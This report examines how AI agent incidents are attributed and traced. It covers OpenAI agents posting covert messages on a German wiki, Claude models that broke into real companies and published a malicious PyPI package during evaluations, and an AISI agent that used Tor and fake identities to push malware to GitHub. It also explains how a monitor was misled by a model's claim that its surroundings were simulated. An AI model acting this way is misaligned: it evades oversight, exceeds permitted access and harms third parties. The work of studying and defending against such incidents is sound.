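This overstates the case because the clues depend on one another. Agents called OpenAIResearcher are likely to attract OpenAI's attention whoever runs them. Suppose that when someone else's agents use such names, the probability of a visit is 16% and not 2%. The ratio for the visit then falls from 20 to 2.5. The halt depends on the visit in the same way. If OpenAI's staff looked into the wiki and found a customer's agents, they could have cut off the customer's access, and the editing would have stopped just as suddenly. If the probability of a halt after such a visit is 40% and not 5%, that ratio falls from 10 to 1.25. The corrected product is

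10 × 4 × 3 × 2.5 × 1.25 = 375

and the final odds are about 42 to 1. OpenAI is still by far the likelier operator, but the chance that the investigator is wrong has gone from about 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 43.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the problem does not depend on the exact figures. Multiplying all five ratios assumes that, if OpenAI was not the operator, five separate coincidences occurred. But one customer testing an OpenAI model on Azure would explain most of them. The public evidence therefore supported OpenAI's involvement in some capacity more strongly than it supported OpenAI as the operator. Ars Technica reports that the researchers called the link to OpenAI an educated guess.

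### What OpenAI has confirmed and disputed

OpenAI did not accept the attribution at first. On the day the research appeared, a spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* quotes the company as saying it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed, and adds that the company disputed that the activity was hacking.

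The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company said in a statement that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards. OpenAI classed the behaviour as misalignment, meaning that the models had not done what their developers intended, and said it had historically treated misalignment as a matter for research publications. By 7 September the European Commission had also confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when the report arrived.

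OpenAI's admission is much stronger evidence of who operated the agents than the public clues, because OpenAI had access to its own records and little reason to claim someone else's agents. When the research appeared, Reuters also cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier.

There is less agreement about what the company did with that knowledge. Reuters' sources also said that some OpenAI investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison points out that this denial leaves open whether anyone else resisted. In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. If its staff did recognise their own agents on 21 June, they knew by then that agents were leaving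 one another messages. That was six days before the first ExploitGym alert that OpenAI described in its later account of the Hugging Face intrusion.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary. It makes outsiders less dependent on finding traces themselves, but OpenAI still does the investigating and decides what to publish.

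### The model, the run and the task

Knowing the operator does not reveal which model wrote the posts. OpenAI compared the behaviour to misalignment it had already described in its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. This comparison is about the kind of behaviour and does not establish that GPT-5.6 was on the wiki. The agents' names don't identify the model either, because they refer only to the company.

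Without transcripts like those METR had, outsiders also cannot tell whether one run on DseWiki used several names or several runs shared one. The total of 3,700 is a count of names, so the number of agents could be higher or lower. Even when a name belongs to a single run, outsiders cannot see how that run reasoned or what it did when it was not posting.

The evidence about the task is somewhat better, because agents copied parts of it into their posts. The researchers think OpenAI had asked the agents to answer difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. But accounts based on the same posts differ. Willison describes a benchmark for web research, while Ars Technica describes what was probably an internal test of hacking ability. The posts could suggest either purpose, because they contained both answers to factual questions and ways around security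 restrictions. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was only testing the agents or also training them.

Willison wonders how so many agents found the same obscure wiki, and suggests that OpenAI may have been training the model as they worked. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that behaviour that earned a high score becomes more likely. If an early run did well because it found answers on DseWiki, later runs might have been more likely to go there too. The early run would have influenced the later ones even if they never read its post, and the wiki's edit history would not record the connection. Willison offers this only as a possibility and would like OpenAI to confirm or deny it.

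The harm to the wiki is easier to establish. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Nobody would have had to delete the pages if the agents had not posted them, so the agents' activity as a whole plainly passes the but-for test. However, any single run may have made little difference to the hours of work. The moderator noticed the harm within about ten days of the first posts but had no obvious way to find out whom to complain to.

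### The search for other sites

After the researchers published their data, volunteers could look for the same patterns elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours he was sharing sites that the original research had not mentioned. Swarmchasers, a group he belongs to, says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

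Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Many looked for strings of data that appeared on DseWiki and on another site around the same time. Others matched usernames, or looked for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. All the investigators who spoke to Reuters put the number above ten, but Reuters could not verify each claim.

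The finds ranged from a few posts to very heavy traffic. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher built, and more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer task on text-sharing sites. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested one news address tens of thousands of times.

Axios wrote on 10 September that volunteers had not yet traced most of the new sites to any company. A string that appears on both DseWiki and a new site can show that the two were part of the same activity, and the new site may then be attributed to OpenAI because DseWiki was. This works well if the string is long and unusual and the dates agree. A shared question about cancer in Iowa is weaker evidence, because several companies may test their agents on the same questions. If a site has only a few posts and no distinctive string, nothing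 connects it to DseWiki.

The volunteers can't get most of the records that might help. On DseWiki, the researchers could see where edits came from and compare the time of a visit from OpenAI's network with the time the editing stopped. Investigators traced some of the other activity to Azure addresses, but a text-sharing site may show the public only the text. Its owner may have fuller logs, or may have deleted them months ago. Reuters contacted the owners of several of the obscure sites, and none replied.

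The agreement among the six sets of investigators is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most of them started from DseWiki or looked for the same patterns, so their counts overlap and they could share the same mistakes. Their method is much better at finding more of the same swarm than at finding other companies' agents, which may have used different names and worked on different questions. A list of sites assembled this way is therefore of little use for comparing OpenAI with its competitors.

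When Reuters asked about the further sites, OpenAI did not confirm or deny that its agents had used any particular one. It said it was conducting a broader review and had not found other activity "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it was still notifying parties affected in less significant ways, but Leitner said the company had not contacted him.

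A site owner with server records can identify agents better than the volunteers could, but may still be uncertain. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), published on 5 October, describes a search of the systems behind Wikipedia and its sister projects. The foundation found edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents, nearly all in test areas that general readers do not see. It found no sign that the agents had used its systems to coordinate. It qualifies most of its attributions with "we believe" or "likely", and complains about how much work they took.

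The foundation believes the same agents made millions of automated requests for data and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches its database of facts. It says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. Even if OpenAI confirmed that every one of those queries came from its agents, the foundation would still have to work out whether the service would have stayed up without those queries. Bots of all kinds accounted for 65% of the most resource-consuming traffic on the foundation's projects in 2025, so the agents were adding to an already heavy load.

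## Anthropic's transcript search: looking for effects that nobody had reported

At Hugging Face and on the German wiki, people outside the AI company noticed the agents' activity and then had to find out who was behind it. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead searched its own large store of transcripts for harm that its agents might have done to strangers, although nobody had complained to it.

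Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic staff stopped all cyber evaluations and began to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

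All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. In these exercises, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a made-up company and came across a real one with nearly the same name. Four runs attacked the real company. They obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data, and at least one run deleted a user's account.
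- An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other targets in search of the flag and broke into one company's application.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that strangers' computers installed.

Actor attribution was easy here because every transcript already belonged to a known run of a known model. It would have been harder for the company that Opus 4.7 attacked. In the company's system, the agent found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the evaluation involved several of Irregular's customers and that different models attacked the same website. Anthropic's transcripts therefore cover only part of what happened to the company. To work out which developer's agents did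 what, someone would have to combine the records of all the developers involved.

### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, which had examined OpenAI's transcripts, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

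An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it an IP address that another machine was using. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

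A person reading the transcript in January would probably have noticed the repeated attempts to quit. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, using automated tools.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Its first scan had covered about 0.03% as many. The new search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

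The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates the assessment to a Wednesday, which was 9 September. A week earlier Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, had written to Anthropic to ask whether it could now affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones, and whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluations. Those logs would be a useful check on the two searches, which both used transcripts, because a network log can record a connection that left no clear sign in what the agent read or wrote.

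### Following one package out of the transcript

Mythos 5's package shows how far one can trace an effect using a transcript. The model found instructions in the fictional company's files telling new employees to install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry where most Python software is installed from. If the model published one, the fictional company's computers would presumably install it and run whatever code it contained.

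The model spent most of its session trying to get the package onto PyPI. It needed an email address to create an account, and most email providers required a phone number. It failed to find money for a phone number, but then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 outside systems installed it and ran its code.

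Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at 15. The package sent the credentials it collected to a place the model had set up, and the model noted installations in its reasoning as they happened, so the count may well come from data that the package sent back. If so, computers that ran the code but couldn't send data out, or sent it only after the model stopped checking, would be missing from both the transcript and the count. PyPI's download records might provide a second count, but a download doesn't show that anyone ran the code.

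The transcript could show that the model had published the package and that something had installed it, but could not reliably show what. The model treated the installing computers as scripted parts of the exercise, and Anthropic had to identify them as real systems. In July, Anthropic described one of them as a security company's scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. The count was still 15, but installing the package on 15 scanners built to handle malicious code does much less harm than installing it on 15 ordinary office computers would have done.

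One scanner leaked its vendor's credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The transcript records the entry because the model carried it out itself. No transcript would record any work the vendor's employees had to do afterwards, such as replacing passwords or checking what the model had read, so Anthropic can learn about that only from the vendor.

### Why a search gives a lower bound

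If every incident a search finds is genuine, the number found is a minimum, because the search can miss others. The transcript may not have been kept, or the searchers may have left it out of the collection, as happened with the January incident. The scan may also fail to flag a transcript that contains an incident, and a reviewer may judge a real incident too minor to report.

Incidents are particularly hard to recognize in this setting because the agents were supposed to be attacking something. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a log full of legitimate attacks. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of incidents and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless runs. In a million runs with 100 incidents, it would flag 99 incidents and about 10,000 harmless runs, so reviewers would have to dismiss about 100 false alarms for every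 real incident.

An agent's own account can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, also a language model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

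The same monitor flagged the research model's transcript, but would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from that transcript alone that the model had harmed anyone. The model's realisation was also unreliable. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

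#### Estimating what two searches missed

With two searches, an investigator can try to estimate how many incidents both of them missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For incidents, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

where N is the total number of incidents, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two searches found, and m is the number that both found.

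Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first search finds 20 incidents and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second search has found 10 of the 20 incidents already known from the first, which suggests that it finds about half of all incidents. If its 15 finds are half of the total, the total is 30:

N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two searches together have found 25 different incidents (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain.

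This reasoning works only if the searches are independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to find an incident whether or not the first found it. Suppose that there are really 60 incidents. In 30 of them the agent wrote openly that it had reached a real company, and in the other 30 it insisted throughout that everything was simulated. Both searches rely on the agent's reasoning, and both miss all the incidents that the agent called simulated. The first finds two-thirds of the open cases and the second finds half, so they find 20 and 15 incidents with 10 in common, as before. The formula still gives 30, and the investigator concludes that five incidents remain to be found when there are 35.

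Searches can also overlap too little. If one mostly covers cybersecurity evaluations and the other coding tasks, they might find 20 and 15 incidents but share only two. The formula then gives 150, even if the true total is not much above the 33 they found between them.

Anthropic's actual searches found three incidents and then four, with three in common. The formula gives a total of four, which would leave none to find. That estimate depends on the searches being independent, but Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second one. Both searches also relied on AI models to recognise an incident, so they may miss the same kinds of incident. Finding all four isn't a demanding test either, because a search with only a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four one time in sixteen.

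An outside search would be more informative. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation that will initially last eight weeks, with access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. If METR uses its own methods and another developer's model, it should be less likely to miss any cases that Anthropic's search missed, though it could still find only what the transcripts contain.

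### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered harmful activity by its agents while the evaluation was still running. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff received an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes the evaluation team began examining the agent's actions, and found it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

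This was faster than Anthropic's discovery, but the alert came from AISI's general security monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the evaluation. The monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so internet use alone was not suspicious. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and if it had used an ordinary connection instead, there might have been no alert.

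After the alert led AISI to one run, staff reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent rather than separate incidents.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, whereas Anthropic's first scan found six in 141,006. Most of the gap probably comes from the conditions AISI's agents ran under. They all had open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that no solution existed within the rules. But experts can check 122 runs far more thoroughly than 141,006, so some of the gap could come from incidents that Anthropic's scan missed.

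People outside AISI had independently noticed the agent's behaviour. The agent had created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper in which someone publicly warns that the proposed change contains malware. A suspicious user also tested the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. These people could see the code and the account names, but the accounts did not belong to real people. AISI had the transcripts that connected the accounts to its evaluation. It told GitHub what had happened and worked with the company to notify the users the agent had contacted.

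AISI reports that the most serious attempts failed and that it has found no resulting harm in the real world, though it acknowledges some limited effects. It is auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

### From the action to the disclosure

A delay in disclosure can include a long period when the operator does not know that anything happened, followed by a period when it knows but has not told the public. How much of the delay falls in each period varies a good deal between cases.

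| Case | Agents acted | Operator found out | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic took about three months to find the April incident and about seven months to find the January one. It published the April incident six days after finding it, so a rule requiring companies to report incidents within a week of discovery would have made almost no difference to that case, while more thorough monitoring of evaluations would have made a large difference to it.

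Delay also limits what the people harmed can do. A company that learns of an intrusion within a day can replace its passwords before anyone uses them again. After several months, it is probably too late for that, and the company's logs may be gone.

Public bodies face the same problem. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. Until then, it had no notification that would have prompted it to look for an AI agent in the portal's records. The dates do not show how much of the delay was spent recognising the access and how much was spent reporting it.

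Manifold Security, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, has counted 59 publicly known incidents, with a median of 70 days to disclosure. The median probably understates the usual delay, because the dataset includes recent incidents only if they were disclosed quickly, and it omits any that nobody discovers.

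## Agent identifiers and activity logs: what they record and where the record stops

When agents got into the Medicare portal or posted on DseWiki, the people running those systems could not reliably tell whose agents they were. An agent identifier is a label or credential that shows others whose agent they are dealing with. In 2024 Chan and colleagues assessed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to improve what they call visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They presented these as options for further research and did not recommend introducing them immediately.

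### The 2024 proposal

Anyone introducing an identifier has to decide which of an agent's outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. The café chain's agent could label every message it sends or only its purchases. The label could be visible to the wholesaler alone or to other agents as well. It could show only that an AI agent was involved, or identify the particular agent. Chan and colleagues also suggest attaching an "agent card" with details such as the agent's goal and permissions, test results for the underlying system, and the people and companies responsible. A regulator that received reports of an agent running a financial scam could use the identifier to find the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

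Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen and stopping them if necessary. It does not require storing the actions, so a company can offer it to customers who refuse logging. But each decision has to be immediate, so it works best for clear rules such as a spending limit. It can also cover several agents together. If many agents overload a server by doing the same harmless thing, a monitor could use their identifiers to show which ones took part. In the café example, the wholesaler could watch for orders that compete for its van, which neither café chain could do because it can't see the other's orders.

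Investigators use activity logs after the event. The company running the agent and the provider of an outside tool can each keep a log and choose how much detail to record.

Chan and colleagues were thinking particularly of delayed and diffuse effects, such as hiring bias that shows up only across many companies. Identifiers could help researchers study these effects without finding a particular agent responsible. If every hiring decision carried a label showing whether an agent had made it, researchers could compare agents' decisions with people's across many companies. They would still have to collect the outcomes separately, such as what happened to rejected applicants over the next two years, because the labels wouldn't record them.

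According to the paper, all three measures are also limited because an agent may start other agents to do part of its work, and in 2024 there were no methods for determining when this had happened.

### What companies have built since

Several parts of the proposal now exist as products. Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud give agents their own identities, and Google ties each agent's credential to the computing environment in which the agent runs, so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests using a standard called HTTP Message Signatures, which works as follows:

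1. OpenAI creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. When the agent contacts a website, OpenAI's software uses the secret key to compute a signature over chosen parts of the request, and attaches it.
3. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, uses the published key to check that the signature matches.

A valid signature is much better evidence than a name like OpenAIResearcher, because only someone with the secret key can produce it. But it identifies OpenAI's service, not necessarily the run or the customer who gave the instructions. It also protects only the parts of the request that the sender signed. If the sender signed only the website's address and the time, the wholesaler can show that the agent contacted its website, but not that the agent ordered forty cases. The standard also allows the sender to sign the request's content.

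Common standards for identifying agents are less advanced. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform for looking up an agent's developer and declared capabilities, and Chinese standards bodies are working on a code for identifying agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on agent identity and authorisation. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as missing infrastructure. They distinguish agents under one organisation's control, agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. A company can require an identifier in its own systems and partners can agree on one, but on the open internet each operator decides for itself.

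Operators cannot label agents they do not know about, and they may not know which agents they have. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. A security vendor commissioned the survey, which did not measure how many agents identify themselves to outsiders.

### From an identifier to a trail of records

To follow an action across several systems, an investigator needs more than a label. A fairly complete arrangement has four parts.

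The software that starts the agent first gives the run a unique identifier. The model should not choose this identifier itself, the way agents did on OpenAI's message board and on DseWiki.

The run then needs permission to act for the purchasing manager. The company's login service can grant this through a delegated credential, a signed token that identifies both the run and the manager and limits what the agent may do. For example, a token might allow run 7F3A to order supplies for the manager, up to €2,000, until midnight. Using the manager's password instead would create another shared account, like the credential that many runs used at OpenAI.

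Delegation is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes each such handover as a potential accountability gap, because systems rarely verify the trust between agents cryptographically. If the purchasing agent passes on its own token, everything the second agent does appears under the purchasing agent's name. The login service can avoid this by issuing the second agent a narrower token that names both agents.

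The third part is a trace, which links the steps of one job. Every record in the job carries a shared trace ID, its own record ID and the ID of its parent, the step that triggered it. Suppose record A is the agent's decision to buy cups, record B is its call to an ordering tool, and record C is the tool's request to the wholesaler. C carries B's ID and B carries A's, so an investigator who starts from C can work back to A.

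A trace does not identify but-for causes, since it looks the same whether or not the purchasing manager would have placed the order anyway. It can also leave out real influence between runs. Agents at OpenAI learned techniques by reading one another's messages, but reading a message is not a call from the run that wrote it. The two runs would have separate traces with no parent linking them, so an investigator would have to compare the contents of the messages, as METR did.

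Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. If two companies each keep a random 10% and choose independently, both halves of a trace survive only 1% of the time. They can avoid this if the first company passes along its decision to keep or drop each trace and the second company follows it.

The last part is tamper-evident storage, which makes later changes to the log detectable. A common method uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if someone alters the text. Each record's fingerprint includes the one before it:

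hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Each record in the log has a fingerprint calculated from that record and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes record 50, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The operator could still recalculate every fingerprint from 50 onwards, so it has to give the latest one to an outsider at regular intervals. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of records.

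This protects existing records, but it cannot reveal actions the software never logged or correct false entries. If an agent wrongly writes that its surroundings are simulated, as Mythos 5 did, the log will preserve that mistake.

### One order through four hops

Suppose the café chain has all four parts in place. Its agent sends the order for forty cases to a tool server, the chain's own program for dealing with suppliers. The tool server passes the order to the wholesaler's API, using the one key the wholesaler has issued to the whole chain. The wholesaler's system then prints a packing slip for the warehouse employee.

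| Information | Agent | Tool server | Wholesaler's API | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agent ordered | yes | no | no | no |
| Run identifier | yes | yes | no | no |
| Who authorised the order | manager | manager | café chain only | café chain only |
| Trace ID | yes | yes | replaced by a new one | no |
| Order number | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Why the flour came off the van | no | no | no | from memory |

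Most of the information does not pass between the two companies. The delegated credential stops at the tool server because the wholesaler accepts only the chain's key. The wholesaler also starts a new trace, a reasonable precaution against relying on an ID that an outsider supplied.

The order number links the two companies' records. The wholesaler creates it, prints it on the packing slip and sends it back to the café chain. If the tool server stored it beside the trace ID, an investigator can go from the slip to the tool server's log, and from there to the run and its transcript. Two companies can therefore trace an order without sharing an identity system, as long as both keep a shared number. Without it, they would have to match times and quantities, which becomes unreliable when the chain sends several similar orders in an evening.

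Even the order number can lead to more than one run. If the tool server combined requests from three branches, for 15, 15 and 10 cases, the order number would lead to three runs. Each contributed to the order, but the records would not show whether the 25 cases left without one of the 15-case requests would have fitted on the van beside the flour.

The records break off at the employee. The café chain cannot trace its order forward to the bakery, and the bakery cannot trace its delivery back, because its delivery number leads to a pallet of flour that stayed in the warehouse. The wholesaler has no record of when the employee moved the flour or for which order, and a better agent identifier would not supply that information.

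### Privacy, power, cost and operators who stay out

Activity logs raise a privacy objection because the log of an agent that does someone's shopping, banking and correspondence is close to a record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because the companies running the agents already see everything that passes through them. In reply to the objection, they mainly propose collecting detail in proportion to risk and limiting who can read it. Researchers might see only totals, while an investigator might have to convince an independent adjudicator before learning a user's name. As a precedent, they cite a US regulator that collects identifying information only from traders above a certain size.

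Identifiers need not reveal anyone's identity, which answers much of the privacy objection to them. The run identifier can be a random number that only the operator can connect to a person. It should also be different for each outside service, or the services could combine their records and track the same user. Logs are harder to make safe because the details that would explain an agent's action are often private.

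These measures could also give more power to companies that already have a lot of it. A handful of firms provide most cloud computing, so asking them to watch for unregistered agents would mean asking them to monitor much of society. If banks and online shops accepted only agents from approved companies, users would have little choice but to use those companies. Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards, open-source tools and free certificates for people who run their own agents. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free security certificates to websites. A free certificate for an agent could show that the same operator sent two requests, but a victim couldn't use it to find out whom to contact unless the issuer had checked the operator's identity.

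Cost is a more practical problem. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that small research teams may be unable to afford a standard designed for the largest laboratories, and proposes common templates and shared testing facilities. These would make logs easier to produce but would do little to reduce the work of reading them, which was substantial even in METR's investigation of a single episode.

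The most serious objection is that operators can choose not to take part. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the identifier out, and an agent can avoid an API by using a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues reply that outside services could refuse agents without identifiers, that cloud providers could question large customers, and that courts could treat operators more leniently if they had followed a standard. Refusal is a strong incentive when an agent needs a bank account. It would have worked on DseWiki only if the wiki had ended open editing. It also doesn't stop an agent that uses a real user's stolen credentials, as happened at Hugging Face.

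Identifiers are most useful for tracing accidents caused by agents whose operators are cooperative. They are still worth having, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had reason to help once they knew what their agents had done. If most legitimate agents carried identifiers, a missing identifier would also be informative. To trace an agent without one, a site owner has to look for other evidence, such as markers planted for the agent to pick up.

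### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires some logging, but only for high-risk systems. These include software for selecting job applicants, so the requirement would normally cover the hiring agent in Chan and colleagues' example, but not an agent that orders paper cups.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article does not require a run identifier or a trace. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to retain any logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months.

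Keeping logs for six months would be enough for many of the incidents so far, but not all. Anthropic took longer than six months to find its January incident, so a log kept only for the minimum time could already have been deleted. A bias in hiring may take years to become visible. The words "under their control" also limit each organisation's duty to its own part of the chain, and these articles don't require two organisations to keep a shared number that would connect their logs.

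Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report once it has established a causal link with its system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so it can't wait until it has ruled out every other explanation. The general deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

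The logging duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Article 73 also concerns high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until those dates.

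Compensation comes under a separate law, Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Normally the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Article 10 shifts part of this burden in several situations:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
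- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- The court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

Suppose someone uses an agent to tidy a home computer and then finds that years of family photographs have disappeared. The manufacturer holds the agent's log and refuses to produce it, so the court presumes a defect. It also presumes that the defect caused the loss, because lost files are typical of a defect in a program that deletes files. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions, and its best defence is a good log, which might show that another program had deleted the photographs the day before.

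The directive also deals with a problem from the café example. If a defect and a third party's action together cause the damage, the third party's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so a human decision in the middle of the chain would not be enough to lower the compensation.

But the bakery would get nothing under this directive, which compensates people rather than companies and does not cover purely financial losses. Claimants also have to know which product to complain about, and they need enough evidence to make the claim plausible before a court will order disclosure. The presumptions determine who loses when evidence is missing, but an engineer trying to prevent the next accident would still have to find out what happened.

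### The US practices of October 2026

US agencies have so far relied on voluntary guidance. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced joint advice with five other agencies, from the United States and four allied countries, on adopting AI agents carefully. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives ten practices for incidents that occur while developers train or test advanced agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to write that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

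The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or on human oversight, even if nobody outside is harmed. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when agents were leaving messages on an internal server, would probably count as at least a near-miss.

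"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent sends out private files because an attacker hid a command in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed. If the agent does the same thing while looking for a way to finish its task, the action is a control incident. The two cases may look identical to the company receiving the files, so an investigator needs a record of what the agent had read to tell them apart.

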